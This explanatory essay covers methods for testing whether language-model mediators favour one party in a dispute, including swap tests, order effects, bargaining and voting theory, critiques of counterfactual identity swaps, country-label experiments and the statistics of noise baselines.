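Christian and Mazor asked models to take sides in disputes, which is closer to judging than to mediation. They wrote 60 disputes and labelled one party "me" and the other "them". They independently varied which party was "me" and which party's story came first, which made 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompts.

From these they calculated how likely a model was to support a particular position whoever held it, and how likely it was to support the user whatever the user's position. They first averaged over the two orders of presentation. This keeps order from distorting the comparison, but it also means the size of the order effect can't be determined from these results.

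### The quota dispute in four versions

Suppose a tester runs the quota dispute with each state as holder and each state first, and averages many runs of each version. The mediator always divides all 100 units, so the claimant gets whatever the holder does not.

| Version | Holder's share | Claimant's share | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X holds, X first | 62 | 38 | 62 |
| X holds, Y first | 58 | 42 | 58 |
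| Y holds, Y first | 54 | 46 | 46 |
| Y holds, X first | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | 56 | 44 | 54 |

The holder averages (62 + 58 + 54 + 50) / 4 = 56 units and the claimant averages 44, so holding the quota is worth 12 units. This difference is the same for both states, since X averages 60 as holder and 48 as claimant, and Y averages 52 as holder and 40 as claimant.

To find the identity effect, the tester compares the holder's average share when X holds the quota, (62 + 58) / 2 = 60, with its average share when Y holds it, (54 + 50) / 2 = 52. The difference is 8 units in X's favour. Someone who saw only the proposals with Y as holder would have little reason to suspect this, since Y always gets at least half.

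The same bias appears in X's mean share. X is the holder in half the versions and the claimant in the other half, so under an impartial mediator X would average 50, however much the role was worth. If holders always got 60, for instance, X would average (60 + 40) / 2 = 50. Here X averages (60 + 48) / 2 = 54 and Y averages 46. X's excess over 50 is half the identity effect, or (60 − 52) / 2 = 4. "4 units above an even share" and "8 units more than Y as holder" describe the same bias, so readers comparing two studies need to know which figure each one uses.

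To measure the order effect, the tester compares the versions in which the holder comes first, which average (62 + 54) / 2 = 58, with those in which it comes second, which average (58 + 50) / 2 = 54. The holder gets 4 more units on average when it comes first.

A tester who ran only two of the four versions might get the identity effect wrong. Suppose X's case came first both times. X would get 62 units as the quota holder and Y would get 50, so the tester would report a gap of 12. That gap adds the order effect to the identity effect, because the holder's case came first when X held the quota and second when Y did. If Y's case came first both times, the gap would be 58 − 54 = 4, because the order effect would favor Y.

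Exchanging the names in place avoids this, because the holder comes first in both versions (62 against 54) or second in both (58 against 50). Either pair gives the correct 8 units here. But the tester can't measure the order effect from either pair alone. In a real test, the bias might also be larger in one order than in the other, and the tester would have to run all four versions to find out.

### A holder who always gets 60

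A mediator that proposes 60 units for the holder in all four versions has an identity effect and an order effect of zero, gives X an average of exactly 50 units, and meets the condition perfectly. A mediator that gives every holder 90 units, or every holder 10, also meets it. The condition only compares proposals with each other, so the tester cannot learn from further swaps whether 60 is the right share.

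Programmers accept the same limitation when they use metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody can say what the correct output is. *GenFair* (2025), which applies the method to bias in language models, describes it as checking whether outputs change as they should when inputs change, instead of verifying individual outputs. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates cosines. The cosine of an angle *x* equals the cosine of 2π − *x*, so a program that gives different answers for the two must contain an error, but a program that answers 0 for every angle would pass.

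Judging the 60 units requires a standard from outside the test, such as a treaty, the states' past catches or a theory of fair division.

### Nash's bargainers

A well-known economic theory of division also has a symmetry condition. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each of two people should expect to get when both can gain by cooperating. He described each possible agreement by its utility to each person, a number for how much that person values the outcome, and set the utility of no agreement at zero. He called a set of agreements symmetric if, with suitable scales for the two utilities, it contains (*b*, *a*) whenever it contains (*a*, *b*). Under his symmetry axiom, the two people then get equal utility. Together with his other assumptions, this axiom implies that they will choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their utilities.

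If the mediator considers only utilities, the swap condition implies Nash's symmetry axiom. Exchanging the parties in a symmetric problem leaves the problem unchanged, so *s*(*x*) = *x*. Then *s*(*M*(*x*)) = *M*(*s*(*x*)) = *M*(*x*), so exchanging the parties also leaves the settlement unchanged, which is possible only if they get equal amounts. The converse doesn't hold, because Nash's axiom applies only to symmetric problems.

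*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives a stronger axiom, anonymity, which also covers lopsided problems. It requires that permuting the parties' payoffs permute the result in the same way, which is exactly the form of the swap condition. Kıbrıs also notes that a bargaining rule can be read either as a description of what bargainers will do or as a recommendation to them, like one an arbitrator might make. A test of a mediator needs to read the rule as a recommendation.

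Nash's rule can favour the holder without favouring either state. Suppose that if the talks fail, the holder gets fish worth 40 units, the claimant gets 20, and conflict at sea destroys the rest. If both states value each unit equally, a holder's share of *h* gives the holder a gain of *h* − 40 and the claimant a gain of (100 − *h*) − 20 = 80 − *h*. The product (*h* − 40)(80 − *h*) is largest when *h* = 60. The holder does better because it has more to fall back on, and Y would get the same 60 in X's position. With fallbacks of 30 units each, the rule would give the holder 50.

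Nash assumes that the people bargaining are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully and are equally skilled at bargaining. He says the symmetry axiom expresses this equal skill. For parties of unequal power, Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of Nash's rule, which give each party's gain an exponent that reflects the party's strength before multiplying the results together.

If X has a weight of 0.6 and Y has 0.4, each state gets its fallback plus its weighted share of the 40 units that agreement saves. As holder, X would get 40 + 0.6 × 40 = 64 units, while Y would get 40 + 0.4 × 40 = 56. A mediator using these weights fails the swap test by 8 units. If the 0.6 weight went to whichever state was the holder, the holder would get 64 units both times and the mediator would pass.

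The parties can therefore be unequal under the swap condition, as long as any difference that affects the settlement is part of the dispute and moves with the role. If X is stronger because of its navy, and the tester wants to allow for that strength, Y must have the navy in the second version.

A mediator may also consider facts that Nash's theory leaves out. Kıbrıs notes that the theory treats two negotiations as the same problem if their payoffs are the same, even if they differ in other ways. With equal fallbacks, it would divide the quota equally even if the holder had spent decades rebuilding the fish stock. A mediator that gave the holder 60 units for that work would depart from Nash's solution but could still pass the swap test, because in the second version Y would be the one that rebuilt the stock.

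For related reasons, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, dropped Nash's symmetry axiom and let the final division depend on the status quo as well as on what happens if talks fail. This led them to a class of solutions instead of one formula.

### May's voters

Voting theory uses the word "anonymity" for a narrower idea. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) shows that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions when a group chooses between two alternatives. Hansen (2009) restates them in lecture slides of the same title. The rule must always give a definite result, which can be a tie. If the group is tied or already leaning toward an alternative, any further shift toward it must make it the winner. The other two conditions concern symmetry. Anonymity,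 which Hansen calls being egalitarian, means that rearranging the votes among the voters leaves the result unchanged. Neutrality means that if every voter reverses their vote, the result reverses too.

In Hansen's examples, counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity but not neutrality, while requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the alternatives breaks neutrality but not anonymity.

Anonymity has the same purpose as the swap condition, which is to stop the result from depending on who someone is. But anonymity requires the result to stay the same when voters are swapped, because the result names an alternative and not a voter. Neutrality is closer to the swap condition in mathematical form, because swapping the alternatives in the input also swaps them in the result. A settlement between X and Y combines the two cases, because the parties who express the preferences are also the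 ones the settlement names.

Under May's anonymity condition, nothing about the voters matters except how they voted. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* connects this condition with the democratic ideal of voting equality among citizens. That is reasonable for an election, but a mediator needs to know more about the parties than how they would vote.

Suppose X votes to leave the whole quota with the current holder and Y votes to transfer it. Let *f* be the voting rule, where 1 means leave it, −1 means transfer it and 0 means a tie. By anonymity, swapping the voters doesn't change the result, so *f*(1, −1) = *f*(−1, 1). By neutrality, swapping the options reverses the result, so *f*(−1, 1) = −*f*(1, −1). So *f*(1, −1) equals its own negative and must be 0. Two parties who want opposite things will always tie under such a rule, and a mediator can break the tie impartially only by using facts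 about the dispute that aren't in the votes, such as who has been fishing there and for how long.

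## When two disputes are identical except for the parties

A valid swap changes nothing relevant to the right outcome. The tester can check this by listing the relevant facts of each version by role instead of by name. In the quota dispute, the list might include the fact that the holder has fished these waters for thirty years and the claimant for five. If the lists match, the swap is valid, and a difference between the two proposals is evidence that the mediator is not impartial. If the lists differ, an impartial mediator may have good reason to propose something different.

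The parties in the quota dispute were easy to swap because X and Y were only letters, and the tester decided everything about them. The name of a real state brings in facts that aren't in the prompt, because the model learned them in training. Only some of those facts matter to any given dispute, so swapping the same two states may be valid in one dispute but not in another.

### Four disputes

Suppose two invented countries, Tavoria and Kelmar, both claim a river valley. The tester makes up the maps, the old treaty and the number of settlers, so when the countries switch roles, each can take on all the facts of the other's case. Only the names stay with the countries, and their sound may suggest a region of the world but is irrelevant to who should have the valley. The swap is therefore valid, and any identity effect is a fault in the model. But no one will ever ask for mediation between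 Tavoria and Kelmar, and a model that favors neither may still favor one side between India and Pakistan.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a harder case because it gives its members different duties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections.

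Suppose Japan complains that China has built an enrichment plant and keeps international inspectors out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state and gives it no general duty to admit them, so a mediator might propose voluntary visits. If the tester swaps the names, Japan is keeping inspectors out of its own plant, which breaches the treaty because Japan is a non-nuclear-weapon state. A mediator that now proposes full inspection is applying the law correctly. The swap is invalid as a test of impartiality because it also changes the accused country's nuclear status, which is relevant to the dispute.

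The tester can't fix this by giving Japan China's treaty status along with its role, because the deadline for becoming a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty passed in 1967. The tester can instead replace China with France, which has the same status, and see whether the model proposes gentler terms. Treaty status could not explain such a difference, though some other relevant fact about the two countries might. If China and Japan are swapped in a dispute over squid catches, their nuclear status also switches sides, but this doesn't invalidate the swap because nuclear status has no bearing on who should catch the squid.

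When a tester swaps the parties to an inspection dispute, a state's record of violations may move with it. Suppose two states disagree about how often inspectors may visit chemical plants, and one of them has hidden plants before. That record is evidence about whether the state's declarations can be trusted, although a violation by a government that fell decades ago is weaker evidence than one from last year. If the states are invented, the tester can give the record to whichever state takes that role. With real states, the model's training data may include the record even if the prompt leaves it out.

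Say the model proposes 12 visits a year when the state with the record is inspected, and 4 after the tester swaps the names. That gap of 8 may be entirely reasonable. The tester then adds to both versions that the inspected state hid two plants in 2019, and the proposals become 14 and 11. The remaining gap of 3 may not be bias either, because one state now has a real record as well as the invented one. The real record may also partly reflect how closely inspectors watched that state, which is the same problem we saw with the Greek shipyard's missing certificates.

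The fourth dispute is between two AI developers negotiating a limit on the computing power that each may use for training. One has ten times as many chips as the other. A limit set at the smaller developer's present capacity would not restrict it now but would keep nine-tenths of the larger developer's chips out of training, so size is relevant to the limit. Size is much less relevant to a clause requiring each developer to tell the other about a dangerous accident. A names-only swap could be valid for the accident clause but not for the limit, so the tester should score the clauses separately.

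Size is easier to swap between the parties than treaty status, because a small developer can buy chips. A prompt that gives it ten times as many chips as its rival describes a fictional but possible situation. Using real developers' names also brings in their safety records and ties to governments, which may be relevant to how much verification each should accept.

### Can anyone change an identity and nothing else?

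Some scholars argue that the difficulty is more fundamental than a few awkward cases suggest. They write about race and sex, mostly in American hiring, policing and university admissions. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues against the idea that discrimination is the effect of race on otherwise identical people. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy makes himself up as a white man and gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 loan.

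1. To measure the effect of race alone, a researcher must change a person's race and leave the person otherwise the same.
2. Race is a social position, made up of a history and the meanings people attach to it. It is unlike a purely physical trait such as freckles.
3. Because of those meanings, the same credential can tell an employer different things about applicants of different races. In a city with segregated and unequal schools, for example, an employer may read the same high school diploma differently.
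4. Two applicants with the same résumé but different races therefore differ in more than race. A researcher who adjusts the résumés to compensate has to judge which differences ought to count.
5. So there is no effect of race alone for a study to measure.

One reply, which Kohler-Hausmann attributes to the statisticians Greiner and Rubin, is that a researcher only needs to change what the decision-maker perceives. This avoids having to change anyone's actual race, and word-replacement tests of language models rely on the same idea. She answers that decision-makers do not perceive a neutral person with a race added. For a model, this means the tester can keep the other words the same but can't ensure that they still mean the same thing.

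Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination. She says they do so because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. In her example, a man and a woman apply for a job with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. If the man gets fewer offers, the matching clothes do not settle whether the employer discriminated, because that depends on what we think employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

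Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one causal link without altering the others. In a well-known case from the 1970s, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35 per cent of the women. Women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap disappeared within departments. A causal analyst would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department.

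Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that a pattern such as more men than women choosing mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category. They compare it to belief in the resurrection, which is part of what makes Catholicism what it is rather than an effect of being Catholic. A researcher who changes such a feature changes the category itself, just as a water molecule is no longer water once a hydrogen atom is removed. They accept that an individual Catholic can reject the Pope, but argue that the category would mean something different if all Catholics did so.

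The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow had already proposed a way around the problem in 2016. As Kohler-Hausmann describes it, they treat race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes name, neighbourhood and dialect, and suggest that researchers vary one stick at a time. She answers that this assumes each stick works the same way outside the bundle. If the sticks get their meaning from being together, we may learn little about race from an experiment that varies only dialect.

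*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart, brings the dispute to machine learning. They argue that the same counterfactual can be true or false depending on which counterfactual worlds we consider. Suppose two testers ask whether a mediator would have proposed the same terms if Uruguay had been in Germany's place. One gives Uruguay an economy the size of Germany's, while the other leaves Uruguay's economy unchanged, and they could get opposite answers from the same model. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that researchers state such choices and the value judgments behind them.

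### From race to nationality

Kohler-Hausmann also applies her argument to states. She asks what it would mean to isolate the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay, and doubts that anything would be left after removing the country's history, institutions, language and culture. Her second and third premises seem at least as strong for states as for people. Suppose the state in a prompt has sent 20,000 troops on an exercise near a disputed island. That is a modest part of Germany's armed forces but nearly all of Uruguay's. A model that rates the Uruguayan exercise as more alarming may be interpreting the prompt well, even though the two prompts differ by only one word.

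The argument is weaker where the law already determines which facts count. A treaty on river water can give an upstream state the same duties whether that state is Germany or Uruguay. The parties can often agree before a test on which other facts are relevant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an exception because it distinguishes between its members.

The reasons for objecting to unequal treatment also differ. For Kohler-Hausmann, turning someone down because of freckles is irrational or mean but lacks the particular wrong of racial discrimination, because freckles carry no comparable social meaning. A party to a mediation has little reason to care about this distinction. If a model gave worse terms to countries whose names begin with a vowel, Uruguay would have a legitimate complaint, even though there is no history of oppressing countries on that basis.

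The argument means that a tester cannot claim to measure the effect of being Germany with everything else held fixed. A swap test can still show that a mediator departed from a standard that requires the same terms for Germany and Uruguay when they have the same role and the same listed facts. This is close to what Kohler-Hausmann thinks audit studies can show, and it is enough to test impartiality if the tester states the standard and the parties accept it.

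Sen and Wasow's suggestion can help explain an identity effect once a tester has found one. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) studied requests for academic papers, data and CVs, a task quite different from mediation. They had five models play a professor who could help only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South (mostly poorer countries). Three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the person from the Global South 75 to 87 per cent of the time. The two small models usually chose the person from the Global North.

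AlDahoul and colleagues then estimated how each model would choose if both countries had the same income per person. The large models' preference mostly disappeared. Claude would choose the person from the Global South 48 per cent of the time, Gemini 60 per cent and GPT-4o 35 per cent. The small models would choose that person only 11 to 13 per cent of the time, so income does not explain their preference for the Global North.

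This is evidence that a tester can separate one component of a country's identity from the rest, at least statistically. But the researchers compared different countries rather than changing one country's income. The country from the Global South was richer in only 6.3 per cent of the comparisons, so the estimates for equal incomes rest on a fairly small part of the data. Whether income should count is a separate question. It may be a sensible way to choose between two people who need a free article, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute over a river valley.

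### False labels on historical events

The experiment by Salnikov and colleagues shows how an incomplete swap can produce an effect that looks like bias. They exchanged the country labels on opposing accounts of history and asked models to judge the accounts, not to mediate. The 109 events came from 55 conflicts and covered every pairing of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 4 Maverick and GigaChat-Max) answered each question three times. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

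Without any labels, GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint in 81 per cent of its answers about events between the United States and China, and GigaChat-Max did so in 71 per cent. The other two models most often answered that both viewpoints were equally correct. Telling the models to be unbiased made little difference to GPT-4o-mini or GigaChat-Max. With correct labels, however, GigaChat-Max chose the American viewpoint only 14 per cent of the time and called the two equally correct 62 per cent of the time.

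The table gives the percentage of answers about these events in which each model called both viewpoints "incorrect or misleading".

| Model | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.5% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.8% | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |

The range rises from 0–9.5 per cent with no labels to 14–76 per cent with swapped labels. Comparing correct labels with swapped ones is fairer, because naming the countries changes some answers by itself. On that comparison, the increase is still large for three of the four models.

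The result may mean only that the models detected a false label. In the researchers' example about the Greek Civil War, the American viewpoint describes crucial US support for the Greek government and mentions the Truman Doctrine. Swapping the labels presents this as the Soviet position. A model with some knowledge of history should reject that label, but none of the four permitted answers let it report that the labels were wrong. The closest was "Both incorrect or misleading."

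Another part of the experiment supports this reading. When Salnikov and colleagues told the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot", all four chose the Chinese viewpoint on these events in at least 93 per cent of their answers, even without labels. The models could evidently tell which account was China's, so they could have noticed when it had the wrong label.

Swapping the correct labels made models reject both accounts more often in 23 of the 24 combinations of four models and six pairs of countries. In the remaining one, GigaChat-Max on Britain and China, such rejections stayed at zero. Bias alone also does not predict this increase. A model that favoured the name "United States" should switch to whichever account carried that name, and a model that favoured the American account should stay with it whatever the label.

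The models could still be biased. GPT-4o-mini's preference for unlabelled American accounts is still unexplained, though those accounts may have been more accurate or better written. Other language models drafted some of the accounts, which the researchers then edited. If a model rejected a scenario only when one particular country was the wrongdoer, that could itself be evidence of bias. To find out what the models were reacting to, a tester could add "the labels appear to be wrong" as a possible answer. The models also gave a reason with each choice, so a tester could count how many reasons mention the mismatch, although a stated reason may not be what produced the answer.

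### Repairing an invalid swap

Testers can use invented countries to check the test before they put in real names. If a model treats Tavoria and Kelmar differently, the tester may have forgotten to move a fact, or the model may be reacting to the sound of a name. Once the model treats the invented countries alike, any difference in how it treats China and Japan in the same text must come from what the model associates with those names. Some of those associations may be relevant to the dispute, so the tester still has to work out how many are.

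Real names can also mean something the tester did not intend. AlDahoul and colleagues found that in 39 per cent of its explanations involving Georgia, Claude noted that the word could refer to the country or the American state. Stating where each party is would prevent this confusion.

Setting the dispute in the future makes some changes more believable. By 2045 the smaller AI developer could have more chips than its rival, and a state that once hid chemical plants could have had twenty years of clean inspections. A future date does not help with nuclear status, because the treaty's 1967 deadline stands unless the parties amend it. Nor does it remove a name's associations. A model told nothing about the intervening years may assume that a state will behave in 2045 much as it does today.

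The tester can fill in those years by stipulating facts, as parties to a lawsuit sometimes do. Both versions might say that neither state has violated the agreement since 2025 and that the mediator should disregard anything earlier. This makes the swap valid if the parties accept that older violations don't matter. The model may still consider them, but if a gap remains, the tester has a good reason to count it against the model, because it was told to disregard the old record.

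Stipulations work less well when they contradict what the model learned in training. A prompt saying that Japan tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 would give both versions of the dispute the same facts, but the model might treat the dispute as a mistake, as the models in the label experiment may have done. A tester can check for this by asking the model, in a separate run, to state the facts it is relying on. If it corrects the prompt, a difference between its proposals for the two versions is hard to interpret.

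Testers can also vary one component at a time. They might give Tavoria a powerful ally, swap the roles, and then repeat the test with a low income instead of the ally. This can show which associations affect the model, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection to the bundle of sticks also applies to this method. Suppose a country gets 2 extra units of quota for having a powerful ally and 1 for having a low income, but 9 for having both. Adding the results of the separate tests would give a total of only 3.

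The tester could run every combination instead. Ten components that are each present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and running each a hundred times takes 102,400 runs before swapping the parties. This is feasible, since AlDahoul and colleagues used about 307,000 prompts. But the results would show how the model treats invented countries with ten known attributes. China has many more, so a tester who wants to know how a model treats China still has to use its name.

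## Telling unequal treatment from ordinary inconsistency

Even when a swap is valid, the two proposals may differ only because the model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the mediator in the quota dispute proposes 60 units for the holder when X holds the quota and 55 when Y does. If its proposals for either version range from 48 to 65, a gap of 5 between two single runs could easily be chance. Before calling the gap an identity effect, the tester has to measure the noise baseline, which is how much the answers differ when the tester repeats or trivially rewords the prompt without swapping the parties.

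The research on noise comes mostly from medicine, and the research on countries comes from legal and political analysis. None of these studies tested a mediator, but the same statistical methods apply.

### Why a model disagrees with itself

Even with the temperature set to zero, a model may not repeat itself exactly. In theory it should, because that setting should make it always choose the most likely next piece of text, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. But *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran five models ten times each at this setting and found that their accuracy on the same questions varied between runs.

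Rounding is one cause of ordinary inconsistency. A company's servers process many users' prompts together, and the make-up of each batch affects the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers. Because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran four small models at temperature zero on their own computer, and three never contradicted themselves. A model they reached through a commercial service still contradicted itself in 22 of 960 comparisons.

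Testing at temperature zero can also mislead. If the model gives one fixed answer to each version of the dispute, rerunning the versions shows no variation, and any difference between them looks like an identity effect. But swapping the parties changes some words in the prompt, and changing a few other words might have altered the answer just as much.

### Repeating the prompt

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model reverses a medical decision when nothing about the patient has changed. They wrote sixteen cases and ran each one ten times through a commercial model, identified in the software as claude-haiku-4-5, which made six yes-or-no decisions per case. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the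 prompt gave no criteria. A mediator judging whether an offer is "reasonable" may well be inconsistent for the same reason.

Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and neither a model's size nor its manufacturer predicted it. Testers therefore have to measure the baseline for the model and settings they are using.

It is tempting to compare this baseline with the share of verdicts that change after a swap, but that comparison is surprisingly insensitive. Let *p* be the chance that the mediator advises accepting an offer when X is the holder, and *q* the chance when Y is. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each version disagrees with probability

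*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right is the average noise of the two versions. The identity effect, *p* − *q*, appears only as its square. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the average noise is 49 per cent and the swap changes 50 per cent of verdicts, so an identity effect of 10 percentage points adds only 1 percentage point. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.7, the swap changes 46 per cent of verdicts, while two runs of the first version disagree 48 per cent of the time. A tester who measured noise only on that version would find that the swap changed fewer verdicts than a repeat run did, and might conclude that the model was fair.

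As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the tester has to look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. In a single dispute, the tester does this by using repeated runs to estimate *p* and *q* separately. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.6, the tester needs nearly 400 runs of each version.

Some testers reduce the noise by running each prompt several times and keeping the majority answer. With five runs, this cut the commercial model's inconsistency by 39 per cent. But the test then measures the majority answer, and the parties will get a single, noisier answer unless the finished product also takes a vote among five.

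### Rewording the prompt

Repeating the same prompt does not measure the model's sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1 per cent of its answers. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance, so the first rate alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

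Yang and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which two Llama models decided whether patients needed treatment. The prompts were edited to change the patient's gender or the writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of model, edit and question, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did. Only 2 of those 14 effects were still significant when the edits were compared with paraphrases instead of reruns.

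A paraphrase also has to change about as much of the text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues changed 5 per cent of the tokens in a prompt, about 5 or 6 per cent of the answers changed for two of the questions. When they changed 60 per cent of the tokens, 13 or 14 per cent of those answers changed. A swap that replaces six country names in a long dispute should therefore be compared with a light edit, because comparing it with a full rewrite would make almost any swap look harmless.

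A model can still favour one party even if swapping the parties changes its answers no more often than paraphrasing does. Paraphrasing may shift answers in all directions, while the swap always shifts them toward the same party. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender altered only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, but making the person female consistently lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40 per cent. Few answers changed because the model was already sure of most of them. A shift of the same size could decide the model's advice in a dispute where the two sides' cases were nearly equal.

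Paraphrases can also overstate ordinary inconsistency. Yang and colleagues accept that a rewording sometimes alters the meaning, which means a real effect has to be larger to be detected. In the ferry dispute, "the yard delivered late" and "the yard failed to deliver on time" report the same fact, but the second sounds more like blame.

Control pairs avoid that problem. The tester swaps two parties that the model has no reason to treat differently, such as invented countries, so the edit is the same kind and size as the one under test. But Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that the sound of an invented name can affect a model's judgment. They asked small models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a conflict. Among eight made-up countries, the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 rated Zhaodong highest and Bretherland lowest, while the French model Mistral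 rated Bretherland highest. Using several control pairs, with names that suggest no particular region, makes it less likely that one such association distorts the baseline.

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a tester runs 200 disputes, once with X as the holder and once with Y, and records whether the mediator advises leaving the whole quota with the holder. In 176 pairs of runs the advice is the same. In 18 pairs the mediator advises leaving the whole quota with the holder only when the holder is X, and in 6 only when it is Y.

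If the mediator treated X and Y alike, each of the 24 changed verdicts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Of the 16,777,216 possible sequences of 24 tosses, 190,051 contain six heads or fewer, a probability of 0.0113. A split of 18 to 6 in Y's favour would have been just as surprising, so the exact sign test doubles this probability, giving a *p*-value of about 0.023. The test excludes the 176 unchanged pairs.

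They do matter for the size of the effect. The mediator favoured X in 9 per cent of the disputes and Y in 3 per cent, a net advantage of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11. The tester has good evidence that X has an advantage but can't estimate its size precisely.

The evidence is weaker still if the tester tried twenty pairs of countries and reported only the most striking. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an impartial mediator has up to a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of twenty independent tests. A common precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. A split of 18 to 6 is then no longer significant.

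A test that finds no shifted verdicts also needs an error bound, because the true rate of shifts could still be above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no shifts in 300 pairs is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is 0.99 per cent. A tester who sees no shifts in 300 pairs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the verdict would change in fewer than about 1 in 100 disputes of this kind. (Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same answer.) The bound applies only to disputes like those tested, because 300 disputes about fish provide little evidence about disputes over airspace.

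Small tests often miss rare effects. If swapping the parties changes the verdict in 2 per cent of disputes, a test of 100 pairs has a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of those disputes. The tester needs 149 pairs to bring that risk below 5 per cent and 228 to bring it below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the verdict in an affected dispute changes on every run. If it changes on only half of the runs, 100 pairs will miss the effect 37 per cent of the time.

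Most models are too inconsistent to return 300 unchanged verdicts in a row. At the 8.7 per cent baseline from the medical study, an impartial mediator would change its verdict in about 26 of 300 pairs. The tester would therefore have to judge impartiality by whether those changes favoured one side.

A tester with a fixed budget must also choose between more disputes and more runs of each. Suppose the true identity effect varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 6 units of quota, chance adds a standard deviation of 8 to the gap between single runs, and the budget covers 500 swapped pairs of runs. Fifty disputes with ten pairs each give an average effect with a standard error of √(36/50 + 64/500), or 0.92 units. Five hundred disputes with one pair each give √(36/500 + 64/500), or 0.45. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends resampling answers to reduce the variance of an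 estimate, but resampling shrinks only the second term under the root. Testing more disputes is therefore better for estimating the average effect, while running each dispute more times is better for finding out which disputes are affected.

### Opposite biases and absolute differences

Opposite biases can cancel in an average, as they did between the companies that favoured men and those that favoured women. Suppose a mediator gives the holder 10 more units when it is X than when it is Y in every fishing dispute, and 10 fewer in every dispute over shipping lanes. If half the disputes are of each kind, the mean identity effect is zero. Also reporting the mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction of each gap, would reveal these biases.

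Absolute differences also have a flaw, because noise can only increase them. If chance alone gives the gaps a standard deviation of 5 units, an impartial mediator will have a mean absolute difference of about 4, compared with about 10 for the biased mediator in this example. A reader who saw only the 4 might mistake it for bias, so the tester also has to report the mean absolute difference for repeated or reworded prompts.

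In real data, opposite biases often cancel out in an average. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored answers to political questions from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). The five American models averaged +0.12 overall, close to neutral, but +0.82 on Taiwan and −1.02 on the dominance of the dollar. A single figure for "US–China bias" would have hidden both results, and only the Taiwan result would matter to a party in a dispute about Taiwan.

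### Two hundred pairs from ten templates

The sign test assumes the pairs are independent, but they usually aren't. Researchers tend to write a few templates and fill in the names of many different parties. If one template contains a phrase that triggers an unusual response from a model, all the pairs made from it may shift in the same direction.

If a test uses ten templates with 20 pairs each, and the results of any two pairs from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be for independent pairs. The 200 pairs then carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 2.6 times the one calculated by assuming independence. If 16 of the 18 shifts toward X came from a single template, the tester has probably found an effect specific to that template.

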